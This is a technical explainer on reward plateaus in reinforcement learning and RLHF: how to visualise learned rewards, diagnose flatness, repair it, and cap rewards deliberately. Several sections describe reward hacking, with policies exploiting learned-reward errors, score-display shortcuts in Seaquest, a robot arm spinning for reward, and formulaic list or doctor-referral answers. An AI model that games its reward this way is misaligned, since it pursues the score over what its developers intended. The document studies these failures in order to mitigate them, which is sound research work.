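Two heatmaps can look completely different and still favour the same behaviour. The main reason is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to the next state s′ by action a to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode, each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the intermediate potentials cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, only the first state's potential remains. The total reward changes by −Φ(first state), whatever the agent does, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

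In the corridor, every step has a reward of −1, so a heatmap of the reward is a single colour. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, cell 5 has a potential of −5 and cell 10 has 0. With no discounting, adding the change in potential to the reward gives −1 + 1 = 0 for a step to the right and −1 − 1 = −2 for a step to the left. These are the optimal advantages from the earlier corridor example. Using plus the distance instead gives a third version of the reward.

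| Potential | Step right | Step left | Total for walking from cell 1 to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −9 |
| Minus the distance | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Plus the distance | −2 | 0 | −18 |

The optimal policy under all three rewards is to walk right. In the last row, each step away from the goal gets a higher reward than each step towards it. But a step left followed by a step right still lowers the total reward by 2, as in the other rows, so the agent never gains from a detour.

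A heatmap that shows only one action can also mislead. *Outcome-Driven Reinforcement Learning via Variational Inference* sets the action to zero when drawing its maps. In the corridor, a map of the reward for stepping right would be uniform in all three versions, even though two of them give different rewards for stepping right and left.

Shaping can also make a reward look informative when it doesn't distinguish between policies. Suppose episodes never end, γ is 0.9, the original reward is 0 everywhere, and the potential is minus the distance. Stepping right from cell 5 then gives a reward of 1.4, and stepping left gives −0.4. But every policy that starts in cell 5 collects a discounted total of exactly 5. An agent that walks left makes up for its low early rewards by getting 0.9 each time it bumps into the wall.

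Rewards with the same optimal policy are not always equally easy to learn from. If every episode continues until the agent reaches the goal, shaping adds the same amount to all episodes that start in cell 1, so the expected policy gradient doesn't change. But suppose training cuts episodes off after seven moves. With the original reward, every episode from cell 1 totals −7. With minus the distance as the potential, the total is 0 for an agent that gets to cell 8 and −7 for one that ends up back in cell 1, so the agent can learn from episodes that never reach the goal. (Cutting an episode off leaves it in a state whose potential isn't zero, so the guarantee about the ranking of policies no longer applies.)

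### Simplifying a reward before plotting it

*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) uses shaping to make rewards easier to read. The method searches for the potential that makes the shaped reward as simple as possible, then plots that reward. It needs only the learned reward's outputs. The potential is a table of numbers in small grids and a neural network trained by gradient descent in larger tasks.

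Two costs measure how simple a reward is. The sparsity cost is the average size of the reward, which is low if most steps have zero reward. The smoothness cost is the average change in reward from one step to the next. Each cost also has a logarithmic version, which for sparsity is the average of log(1 + |r|), where r is the reward at a step.

In the corridor, the logarithmic sparsity cost over all 18 possible moves is 0.69 for the flat reward and 0.53 for the version shaped by minus the distance. The method would therefore replace the uniform map with one in which left and right can differ. It would not reliably pick the helpful version, because some potentials that make many steps left look better also reach 0.53. (This calculation does not come from the paper.)

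Jenner and Gleave first tested the method on rewards they had written themselves and then disguised by shaping. In a 10-by-10 grid, one reward was 1 at a goal in the corner and 0 elsewhere, and another favoured a particular diagonal path. Even after random shaping, the method recovered something close to the original.

Learned rewards were harder to simplify. The team trained rewards on simulated preferences and, using AIRL, on demonstrations. In the grids, the preference-based rewards still looked very noisy after simplification, though the goal tended to stand out a little more. The AIRL rewards differed even more from the true reward, and shaping could not remove the difference.

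In mountain car, where an underpowered car has to get up a hill, simplified preference-based rewards were noticeably easier to read than the unsimplified ones, especially when the simulated judges had rewarded progress. Some noise remained, which Jenner and Gleave conclude probably reflects errors in the learned reward, because the method had produced clean curves from simple shaped versions of the true reward. The paper presents plots as evidence but doesn't test whether they help people find faults more often or faster.

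Looking for plateaus requires both the raw and the simplified reward. Simplification helps show what behaviour a reward favours, but it can remove the step-by-step guidance that makes learning easy. If it turns a gradual slope into a single spike at the goal, the simplified reward will show a plateau that the agent never faces. Jenner and Gleave mention this limitation, noting that shaping can make training easier or harder.

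### What the reward responds to

A saliency map shows which parts of an input affect the reward. Michaud and colleagues used one kind that shows the derivative of the reward with respect to each pixel, and another that shows how much the reward changes when one region of the image is blurred.

A two-valued reward has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so its gradient map is blank even where a policy could learn from the jump between the two values. Blurring changes the image by more than the tiny amount a derivative measures, so it may switch the reward from one value to the other.

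The gradient maps helped to uncover the shortcut described earlier, a high reward whenever no goal block is visible, by showing that the image before a move hardly affected the reward. The researchers confirmed the shortcut with hand-made images. The reward was close to 1 after they deleted the goal and strongly negative after they added many goals.

The blur maps also revealed a shortcut in the Atari game Seaquest, where the reward network focused most consistently on the score display. Removing the display made its rewards much noisier, but a policy trained on them still scored 540, compared with 712 for one trained with the display. In Breakout, the network focused mostly on the ball, and removing the score did not affect its rewards.

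Based on their results, Michaud and colleagues warn that a large change in the reward may have no effect on the trained policy, while a small change, such as swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states, can affect it greatly. They also warn that saliency maps may give a false sense of security because they are not guaranteed to reveal a fault.

The slope is more useful when combined with the range over which each input varies. Tien and colleagues compared a saliency map of their robot-arm reward with a map of each feature's range during an episode. One joint's velocity had a positive slope and a wide range, which explained why the arm earned a high learned reward by spinning. A feature that never changes would leave the reward flat along the policy's path, even if its slope were steep.

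*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents an open-source library for inspecting the internals of language-model reward models. Its main tool applies the final reward layer to the model's internal state after each earlier layer, which shows where the reward margin between two answers develops. In an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, the margin reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM this happened earlier, between 64% and 78% of the way through on average.

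The final margins were about 4 to 10 units for Skywork and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. The smaller margins don't show that ArmoRM is flat, because the two models use different units and ranked similar shares of a set of diagnostic pairs correctly (93.5% for Skywork and 94.2% for ArmoRM).

The library can also calculate how much each component contributes to the reward, but this is a poor predictor of how the reward would change if the component changed. For one Skywork pair, a component in the last layer contributed most, at 5.6 units, but replacing component outputs with those from the rejected answer had the largest effect in the first layer, at 30.3 units. Across six such tests, each on a single pair, the two measures had rank correlations between −0.45 and 0.13. The replacement test is therefore better for finding the layer that flattens a reward, although it takes about 30 minutes per pair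 compared with 10 seconds.

### Along a trajectory and between two inputs

When a task has too many states for a heatmap, one can plot the reward at each step of an episode. A plateau appears as a long level stretch. Jenner and Gleave made this kind of plot for mountain car, using episodes from an expert.

A flat line in a plot of the reward along an expert's episode does not always mean that the reward has a plateau. If the corridor's reward is the optimal advantage, an expert who walks right earns 0 at every step, even though the reward favors the right action in every state. Plotting the reward for the actions the expert did not take makes this preference visible. In the corridor, the line for steps left would lie at −2. It also helps to plot episodes of clumsy behavior, since a new agent will spend its time in the states they contain.

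A slice shows how the reward changes between two chosen inputs. Take a bad state x₀ and a good state x₁, move from one to the other in small steps, and plot

r((1 − t)x₀ + t x₁), for t from 0 to 1

A flat section followed by a jump suggests a two-valued reward, while a curve that levels off near x₁ suggests saturation. This only works if the points in between are realistic. The midpoint between two photographs, for example, is a double exposure, and the reward there may not affect any policy. A slice also covers only one direction, so the reward may be flat along it and still rise in another.

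Text can't be varied continuously, so one can either edit an answer step by step from bad to good and score each version, or change the reward model's internal state. Nadaf does the latter by adding different amounts of a direction that represents a concept, such as agreement, and plotting the reward. Skywork's plots were almost perfectly straight, but this is weak evidence about whether the layers below the final reward layer saturate. Each of the six slopes is 2.8 to 3.0 times the concept's alignment with the final layer, and a linear final layer would produce this pattern by itself.

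### Learned return against true return

If the true reward is available, as in simulations, one can plot the learned return (total reward) of many clips or policies against their true return. On a plateau, the points form a horizontal band, since the true return varies while the learned return doesn't. A downward slope means that the learned reward favours the wrong behaviour.

Tien and colleagues' robot arm falls into the second group. The policy trained on the learned reward had a learned return of 45 and a true return of −43, while the policy trained on the true reward had a learned return of 3 and a true return of −6. The learned reward therefore separated the two policies clearly but in the wrong order.

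Researchers can also compare the learned return with the true score over time in a relearning test. In an Atari example from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), the learned return climbs while the game score falls sharply, which rules out a plateau in the learned reward as the cause of the falling score.

Measures based only on ranking can't detect a plateau. *Reward Learning with Trees* uses rank correlation to draw a map on which similar reward functions lie close together. The map helps show whether repeated training runs agree. But a learned reward of 1, 0.99, 0.01 and 0 for four answers would appear at the same point as a true reward of 3, 2, 1 and 0, because both rank the answers in the same order, even though the learned reward is nearly flat between the top two answers and between the bottom two.

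*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes simple automatic rules for flagging suspicious runs when a language model wrote the reward. One warns that the reward may be too weak if both the mean reward and the success rate are below 0.1. Another reports a learning plateau if, after more than 1,000 episodes, the success rate has improved by less than 5% over the test period, but the default test is 500 episodes long, so this rule is normally inactive. The first rule would not work for a reward model trained on comparisons, because adding 1 to every reward would turn off the warning without making the reward any less flat.

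### Finding the cause

The following order starts with the cheapest checks and leaves those that need new human judgements until last.

1. **Display artefact.** Print the raw rewards for a few inputs from the apparent plateau, before any clipping, smoothing or colouring, and calculate them again in 32-bit precision. If they now differ clearly, the plot or the rounding created the plateau. If training uses the same clipping or rounding, though, the policy faces that plateau too.

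2. **Constant reward.** Calculate the margins on the reward model's own training pairs. If nearly all are close to 0 and the average loss is close to 0.69, the reward is constant even where it has data. For a discriminator trained on demonstrations, the equivalent sign is an output near 1/2 for both the expert and the learner.

3. **Saturated output.** If the network ends in a sigmoid or tanh, compare the values just before and just after that function. Values of 5 and 8 before a sigmoid become 0.9933 and 0.9997 after it. A clear difference before the function and almost none after it means that the output has saturated. If the values before the function are also nearly equal, the cause lies elsewhere.

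4. **A policy that samples only one level.** Ask people to compare pairs of the policy's own answers, and score a clearly better answer from another source. If people see no difference between the policy's answers and the better answer gets a much higher reward, the reward model is working. The policy simply doesn't write anything good enough, or bad enough, to earn a different reward.

5. **A region without data.** If people do prefer some of the policy's answers but the margins remain close to 0, the reward model is missing a real difference. Count how many training pairs come from that region. In a grid this means counting visits to each cell, and for text one can measure how far the policy's answers lie from the nearest training answers in the network's last hidden layer. If there are few, collect comparisons there, retrain the reward model and measure the margins on new pairs from the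 same region. Larger margins in the direction that people prefer confirm that data were missing. If the region already had plenty of comparisons, the likelier causes are the labels, the loss or an input that the network never receives.

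## Repairs, and flattening on purpose

The right repair for a flat reward depends on what made it flat.

| Cause | Repair |
|---|---|
| Nobody compared the kind of answer the policy writes | Collect comparisons between the current policy's own answers |
| Labels record only which answer is better | Repeated or graded judgements, used as soft labels or margins |
| Training keeps widening the margins on easy pairs | A penalty or prior that limits the growth |
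| A final sigmoid or rounding step removes small differences | Use the values from before that step |
| A single network has accidental peaks or steps | Average several networks |
| The policy never reaches a higher reward | Intermediate rewards, or supervised fine-tuning first |

### Why rescaling cannot break a tie

The simplest repair is to multiply the rewards by a large number, which can help if the rewards differ slightly. But if answers A and B both have a reward of exactly 2, any function of the reward gives both the same value, so multiplying, taking logarithms or dividing by the standard deviation can't separate them. Discarding groups with equal rewards also leaves the tie in place.

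The missing difference may still exist earlier in the network. If two answers have values of 7 and 8 just before a sigmoid, their outputs are so close to 1 that bfloat16 rounds both to exactly 1. The difference can't be recovered from the rounded rewards, but a developer can use 7 and 8 as the rewards instead.

### Comparisons from the current policy

If the training data contain no pairs like the policy's answers, collecting comparisons of those answers adds the missing terms to the loss. In the Pythia experiment by Razin and colleagues, reward models trained with more on-policy pairs had higher reward variance.

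In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on answers from 17 language models. They then tested them on new prompts, with answers from either the same 17 models or four others, again using ArmoRM for the true preferences. A reward model trained with the usual loss had a rank correlation with ArmoRM of 0.705 on answers from the same models and 0.587 on answers from the other four.

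In on-policy comparisons, judges may disagree or declare ties because a policy's answers to one prompt are often similar. The comparisons also go out of date as the policy changes, so developers have to keep collecting new ones.

### Labels that record the size of a difference

When several people judge the same pair, the share p who prefer the first answer can serve as a soft label. The loss for a margin m becomes

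loss = −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m)

Unless the judges are unanimous, this loss is lowest at a finite margin, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of judges who chose the preferred option. Training stops widening the margin once it reaches that value.

Annotators can also grade the difference, for example as slightly or much better. The developer converts the grade into a number M and trains with

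loss = −log σ(m − M)

At a margin of 3, the loss pushes the margin wider with a strength of 0.05 if M is 0 and 0.27 if M is 2. It keeps pushing after the margin has passed M, so M is not a limit. But if each pair's margin can grow freely, the margins of a pair with M = 0 and a pair with M = 2 eventually stay about 2 apart, which preserves the graded difference.

In *ChARM*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) set M without asking annotators for grades. Their reward model scores role-playing dialogue and can still generate text, so they use it to calculate each answer's surprise, or how improbable the answer is under the model. M is the rejected answer's surprise minus the preferred answer's. They report a 13% improvement in preference ranking over the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The method also adds training pairs that the reward model helps select, so the adaptive margin may not account for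 the whole gain. If surprise is summed over tokens, as in the formula, a longer rejected answer tends to increase M regardless of its quality.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) includes a more direct comparison on role-playing data. Adding a margin to the Bradley–Terry loss raised accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%, and from 73.8% to 75.3% when the training data also included general conversations. These figures measure ranking accuracy and don't show how much faster a policy would learn.

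### Ordinal ratings

The main proposal of *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* is a reward model that gives each answer a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. Training maximises the probability that a rating drawn for the preferred answer is higher than one drawn for the rejected answer. A tie counts as a failure, so training pushes the two distributions apart.

The reward is the average rating, weighted by the probabilities. Suppose the model gives answer A a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and gives answer B a 90% chance of a 7 and a 10% chance of an 8. Their rewards are 7.4 and 7.1. Using the most likely rating instead would give both answers a 7. In the paper's experiments, this shortcut lowered performance by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because it produced so many ties.

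With a 32-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 74.2 on four reward-model benchmarks, against 71.3 for the best earlier model in the comparison. Some of that gain comes from the underlying language model. When the researchers kept the language model and switched to the Bradley–Terry loss, performance fell by only 1.1% to 2.1%.

The method can also use labels of absolute quality, with ratings of 7 to 9 for good answers, 4 to 6 for normal ones and 1 to 3 for bad ones. The first version created a new plateau. For a pair with one good and one bad answer, it rewarded all ratings within the correct band equally, so training did not favour a 9 over a 7. The final version also counts correctly ordered ratings outside the two bands, which restores the incentive to rate towards the ends of the scale. Removing this change lowered accuracy on a benchmark of correct and incorrect answers by 1.0%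 to 2.9%, with the largest losses on answers that differed only slightly.

The final version pushed the scores of expert-selected good answers to between 7 and 9 and those of bad answers to between 1 and 3. Clear bands help a developer set a threshold for acceptable answers. But if most good answers end up near 9, a policy that already writes good answers gets little extra reward for improving them. The paper's main experiments measure accuracy and calibration and do not test this effect on policy training.

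### Penalties on the reward

Hong and colleagues address a reward model's tendency to overfit its training pairs. The reward is the product of three quantities: the length of the final layer's weight vector, the length of the network's last hidden state, and the cosine of the angle between them. During ordinary training the weight vector's length stays near 1, while the hidden states become longer and vary more in length. The researchers argue that this spread makes rewards unreliable on unfamiliar answers. Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty:

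loss = Bradley–Terry loss + λ × (average reward in the batch)²

This penalty doesn't limit margins directly. Rewards of 1 and −1 average zero, and so do rewards of 10 and −10. For random batches of B pairs, the expected penalty before multiplying by λ is

μ² + V/B

where μ is the average reward over the whole dataset and V is the variance of the pairs' midpoints, a midpoint being the average of a pair's two rewards. The penalty therefore pulls every pair's midpoint towards zero and fixes the overall level that comparisons leave open. Any effect on the margins has to come indirectly, through the network's shared parameters. (The paper gives a gradient proportional to each answer's own reward, but differentiating the penalty gives every answer in the batch the same gradient, proportional to the batch average.)

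On RM-Bench, a test of ranking accuracy, the penalty helped with subtle differences and hurt on easy pairs:

| λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The overall figure hardly changed. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on which differences the policy still has to learn. A policy that already avoids bad answers mostly needs to learn subtle differences.

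The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the rewards. With the ordinary reward model, the learned reward kept increasing, but the ArmoRM score stopped rising in the second half of training. With the penalty, both rose throughout. In a larger test with 8-billion-parameter reward models, they report 40% shorter answers and a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark.

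The result may not carry over to every reward model. *BaseReward* (2025) tested a similar penalty, with weights up to 0.1, on a reward model for text and images and left it out of its standard recipe.

A later paper with the same first author limits the margins themselves. The Bayesian reward model that Hong and colleagues introduced in 2026 reads N example comparisons along with each prompt and answer. It predicts a distribution over the probability that a judge prefers one answer, and a penalty of weight λ/N pulls this distribution towards a uniform one. From the paper's formula for the optimum, the best margin for a training pair is

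m = log(1 + N/λ)

With eight examples, the limit is 4.4 for λ = 0.1 and 2.8 for λ = 0.5. It is the same for narrow and wide differences, so it stops the margins from growing forever but adds no information about spacing.

The paper tested these rewards by training a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics with GRPO. Before training, the policy scored 37.2% on MATH500, a set of 500 problems.

| Reward used in training | Accuracy on MATH500 |
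|---|---|
| Exact match with the right answer | 50.4% |
| Bradley–Terry reward model | 51.4% |
| Bayesian, λ = 0.5 | 50.2% |
| Bayesian, λ = 0.1 | 53.8% |

The weaker penalty, which allows wider margins, gave the better result. Its lead of 12 problems over the Bradley–Terry model could be due to chance, or to the two reward models being built on different language models.

A penalty can also flatten a reward where it should be flat. *reWordBench* (2025) trains a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. This training reduced the drop in the model's accuracy when inputs changed in ways that shouldn't affect the ranking, except on safety questions, which the training data did not explicitly cover. Policies aligned with the model also produced better outputs, as rated by a language model.

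### Averages and intermediate rewards

Averaging several networks can turn steps into a slope. Suppose five reward models for the ten-cell corridor each jump from 0 to 1 once, at cells 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 respectively. Their average rises by 0.2 at each of those cells. If all five jump at cell 6, the average has the same single step. An ensemble therefore helps when the networks' errors differ, as in the "stay inside" experiment by McKinney and colleagues, but not when the same gap in the data makes every network flat.

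When the reward model is right but the policy never succeeds, an extra reward for partial progress can help. In the earlier corridor example, with seven random moves from cell 1 and a reward only in cell 8, about 94% of batches of eight episodes contain only zeros. Adding a reward of 0.1 the first time an episode reaches cell 4, which happens in 41% of episodes, leaves only about 1.5% of batches with the same reward in every episode. (This calculation does not come from a published paper.) The extra reward has to be limited to once per episode, since an agent could otherwise collect it repeatedly by moving in and out of cell 4. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem more generally.

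### Why a high learned reward may be misleading

All these repairs aim to make the reward vary more where the policy needs guidance. But a policy can over-optimise a varying reward, a form of reward hacking in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true quality levels off or falls.

One reason is that choosing answers with high learned rewards also selects for errors that inflate the score. Suppose the learned reward is an answer's true quality plus an error, where quality and error are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Among answers with a learned reward of 4, the average quality is only 2. If the error variance is 4 instead, the average quality is 0.8. Errors are likely to be larger on answers unlike the training data, and optimisation pushes the policy towards such answers.

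Some developers therefore flatten the top of the reward deliberately. The policy then gains little by raising a reward that is already high.

### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive one such transformation from a definition of a good answer.

1. For each prompt, choose a reference answer with reward r_ref. Call an answer good if a judge would prefer it to the reference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer with reward r is good with probability σ(r − r_ref).
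2. The aim is a policy that writes what the starting policy would write, given that the answer is good. By Bayes' rule, each answer's probability should be proportional to its starting probability times σ(r − r_ref). To control how far the policy moves, raise the second factor to the power 1/β.
3. Training on a reward u with a KL penalty of weight β makes each answer's final probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(u/β).
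4. The two expressions agree if u = log σ(r − r_ref).

The transformed reward u preserves the order of the answers but changes the spacing. Its slope is

du/dr = σ(−(r − r_ref))

The slope is 0.993 at five units below the reference, 0.5 at the reference, and 0.0067 at five units above it. The policy therefore keeps almost its full incentive to improve poor answers but has almost none to improve very good ones.

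Suppose judges prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second answer against the first by about 10, while training on the transformed reward multiplies them by 1.01. Wang and colleagues argue that the smaller change is more sensible, because a reward model probably can't distinguish such answers reliably.

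### The experiment

Wang and colleagues trained separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, each with 220 million parameters, on human comparisons of chatbot answers. They then used PPO to train a small PaLM 2 language model on either the raw or the transformed reward, at many strengths of KL penalty.

For harmlessness, the reference was a refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was the 85th percentile of the rewards, estimated from 64 answers per prompt sampled from the starting policy. A larger reward model and a separate PaLM 2 model judged the results. In both evaluations, the transformed reward gave higher win rates at every distance from the starting policy.

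The policies trained on transformed rewards wrote fewer answers with very low or very high learned rewards. They also relied less on two shortcuts that the raw rewards encouraged: formatting helpful answers as lists, and answering sensitive questions by recommending a doctor, therapist or other professional.

The larger reward model learned from the same human comparisons as the smaller ones, so it may share some of their errors. The PaLM 2 judge's agreement makes shared errors a less likely explanation for the result. However, the reward models were small, and a more accurate one might need less protection.

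The transformation can also combine rewards. Suppose one answer beats the references 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while another beats them 45% and 99% of the time. Their raw rewards have the same sum, so training on that sum would favour neither. With β = 1, the sum of the transformed rewards favours the balanced answer by a factor of about 1.8, because a very high score on one quality can no longer make up for a poor score on the other.

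### Sigmoids and clipping

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses the sigmoid without the logarithm. Its reward is σ(r − r_ref), the reward model's probability that the policy's answer beats a reference answer, averaged over several references. A simpler approach clips the reward, replacing every value above a chosen ceiling with the ceiling. The table compares the slopes for a single reference, with the ceiling set at r_ref.

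| Reward minus reference | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 1 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0 |

The sigmoid is flat at both ends and gives the strongest signal when a policy's answers score close to the reference, so the paper centres the rewards to make training start there. If every answer to a prompt scores far below the reference, the sigmoid creates a plateau that stalls learning, but the log-sigmoid does not. Clipping leaves rewards below the ceiling unchanged but makes all rewards above it equal.

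GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can partly undo a smooth ceiling. Answers that score 5 and 8 units above the reference have log-sigmoid rewards of −0.0067 and −0.0003, and the division can scale this difference back up. A hard clip avoids this if every answer in the group exceeds the ceiling.

### Separation against hacking

A ceiling slows useful learning as well as hacking. Suppose four equally likely answers have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the reference is 2. The log-sigmoid shrinks the gaps between neighbouring rewards from 1 each to 0.38, 0.62 and 0.81, from the top down, and reduces the reward variance from 1.25 to 0.47. If the best answer really is better than the second, the policy now learns this more slowly.

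Suppose the policy finds a trick that scores 8 units above the reference, while an honest answer scores 3 above it. With β = 1, the raw reward multiplies the odds of the trick against the honest answer by 148, and the transformed reward multiplies them by 1.05. If the honest answer to a harder prompt scores 3 below the reference, the transformed reward multiplies the odds of the trick by about 21. The ceiling therefore gives much weaker protection where honest answers score poorly.

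The strength of the KL penalty matters too. Above the reference, the log-sigmoid can rise by at most log 2, so it can multiply an answer's odds against a reference-level answer by at most 2^(1/β). That is a factor of 2 for β = 1 but 1,024 for β = 0.1. So when the KL penalty is weak, even a small reward difference near the ceiling can be worth pursuing.

Widening the gaps between rewards carries the opposite risk, because the policy moves faster toward whatever the reward model scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake. This happened with the highest-variance reward model in the 2025 experiments by Razin and colleagues.

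### Where to put the ceiling

If the reference is far below the policy's typical answers, almost everything the policy writes falls on the plateau. If it is far above them, the transformation has almost no effect until the policy improves.

Wang and colleagues found that using zero as the reference for every prompt in the helpfulness task performed worse than the raw reward. Each prompt's reward level is arbitrary, so zero might be a very good score on one prompt and a very bad one on another. Subtracting each prompt's reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, because it shifts all of a prompt's rewards by the same amount.

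They recommend a reference that represents a good answer, is within the policy's reach, and lies where the reward model is still reliable. The 85th percentile of the starting policy's rewards worked well as a default for helpfulness. When they trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, they lowered the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile, because pursuing both goals already made it harder for the policy to reach the ceiling too early. They say their choices for combined rewards are probably not optimal.

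A ceiling set at a percentile of the rewards for the starting policy's answers reflects what that policy can achieve, and the reward model may stop being reliable at a different level. To find that level, developers could ask people to compare answers at increasing levels of learned reward and set the ceiling where a higher reward no longer predicts which answer people prefer. They would have to repeat the check as the policy changes, because new kinds of answers can get the same high rewards for different reasons.

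## Defect or inherent property

Developers repair some plateaus and create others on purpose, so a plateau is not always a fault. Anyone who asks whether plateaus are defects needs to keep three claims apart:

- The data permit a plateau if some reward function with that plateau fits them as well as any other does.
- Training produces a plateau if the network, loss and dataset that a developer actually uses lead to a reward that has it.
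- A plateau harms a policy if the policy would improve faster, or end up better, with a different reward for the same goal.

Each claim can be true without the others. A strict ranking of four answers is consistent with rewards of 1, 0.999, 0.001 and 0, which are nearly flat at the top and bottom, but training with a separate, unbounded score for each answer spaces the rewards almost evenly. A reward model with a sigmoid output can give answers A and B the same reward even when every judge preferred A, though a gap would fit the data better. Neither plateau harms a policy that already writes only the best answer.

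Skalse and colleagues provide a formal test for whether ambiguity in the data matters. Let data(R) be the data that a true reward R would generate, and use(R) whatever a developer wants to compute from it. Learning may return any reward R′ with data(R′) = data(R). The ambiguity is harmless if use(R′) = use(R) for every such reward. With error-free comparisons, for example, R could be 3, 2, 1 and 0, and R′ could be 1, 0.999, 0.001 and 0. Both rewards have the same optimal policy, which is always to write A, but 1,000 training steps on each produce different policies. The ambiguity therefore matters if the developer wants the policy those steps produce.

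### The inherent argument

1. A comparison records which of two answers is better, not how much better.
2. Rewards with the same order but different spacing therefore fit the comparisons equally well.
3. Some of those rewards are nearly flat over the answers that a policy writes.

The data therefore permit a plateau. Two papers treat the missing information as a basic limit of comparisons, although neither discusses plateaus. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm using only comparisons can always select the most preferred language model. In their example, one model gains 100 units by correcting a dangerous medical error, while another gains 0.2 units on each of two other prompts. The comparisons favour the second model by two to one.

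*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) extends the problem to unlimited, error-free comparisons collected during training. Suppose a language model can't tell three questions apart and must use one strategy for all of them. This example is from the paper, and the values below are one way to fill it in.

| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
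|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C, if it does well on question 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| C, if it does badly on question 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 |

C comes second on every question in both cases, so the comparisons are identical. But the best strategy is C in one case and A in the other. Standard RLHF behaves like a vote that adds up ranks, so it picks A in both cases.

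These examples concern trade-offs between prompts. The three premises are enough for a plateau within one prompt, provided that comparisons show only which answer is better. If judges disagree more often about similar answers, comparisons also indicate how much better. Sun and colleagues show that an error in the predicted probability p causes an error in the margin roughly 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large. This factor is 4 when judges split evenly and 101 when 99% of them agree, so disagreement measures small differences much better than large ones. It can therefore expose a false plateau. If A and B were equally good, A would get at least 16 of 20 votes only 0.6% of the time, so a result like that suggests A is better.

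Zhao and colleagues reply that nobody can verify whether disagreement tracks the strength of a preference, and that a developer would need to know the exact relationship in advance. Whitfill and Slocum add that nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling error, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, so the votes look the same even though much more is at stake in the medical case.

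Zhao and colleagues also prove that comparisons can be insufficient even when the relationship is known. In their theorem, an answer worth u₁ beats one worth u₂ with probability u₁/(u₁ + u₂). Answers worth 0.8 and 0.4 therefore split the judges 67 to 33, and so do answers worth 0.08 and 0.04. The votes don't show how much the question matters, but they do rule out a tie between the two answers. The theorem therefore supports the argument that the problem is inherent for trade-offs between prompts, but not for a plateau within a single prompt.

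Graded judgements avoid the guesswork about noise. Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. The labellers reported that this took 6–10% longer than choosing the better answer. One pair got a value of 6.34 because the rejected answer consisted only of "#NAME?", and another got 0.13 because both answers were accurate. For a pair with value w, the loss is

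loss = (r(better answer) − r(worse answer) − w)²

If people would pay w for an improvement, giving both outcomes the same reward adds a loss of w², so a plateau no longer fits the data. A model trained on these payments predicted payments for unseen pairs with 55.92% less squared error than a model trained on comparisons. The test favours the first model because it was trained on the same kind of label, and a difference in units could explain part of the gap.

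According to *ResponseRank* (2025), learned differences in reward are meaningful only between answers, or features of answers, that similar training comparisons connect. Even thousands of graded judgements about poems would therefore be consistent with a reward that is flat across proofs. They would also be consistent with a steep one, so the argument that flatness is inherent can't show which one training will produce.

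### The defect argument

The learned reward function depends partly on choices that developers can change, such as the output function, the loss and the training pairs. If a better choice would have prevented the plateau, the plateau is arguably an implementation defect.

Song and colleagues take this view of reward collapse, which they blame on the loss function. They also suspect that collapse partly explains why GPT-4 became poorly calibrated after RLHF, though they did not test this. In the Pythia experiment by Razin and colleagues, replacing the training pairs with on-policy ones doubled the reward variance, which supports the premise that training choices matter.

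The premise that a better choice is always available is harder to defend. If people find two answers equally good, an ideal reward model gives them equal rewards. A defender of the argument can accept this, because a correct tie doesn't need fixing. Uninformative comparisons are a bigger problem. Knox and colleagues mention chess, go and football as tasks whose reward is constant until the end. Judges who count only the reward inside a clip must rate any two mid-game clips equal.

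The developer could show judges complete games instead. But a preference for wins over losses constrains only each game's total reward, so a reward that stays flat until the final move still fits the judges' preferences. Asking which player made better decisions would provide information about earlier moves, if the judges know the game well enough. If failing to find judges who can evaluate every move counts as an "avoidable choice", the defect argument becomes true by definition and no longer helps a developer who can't find them.

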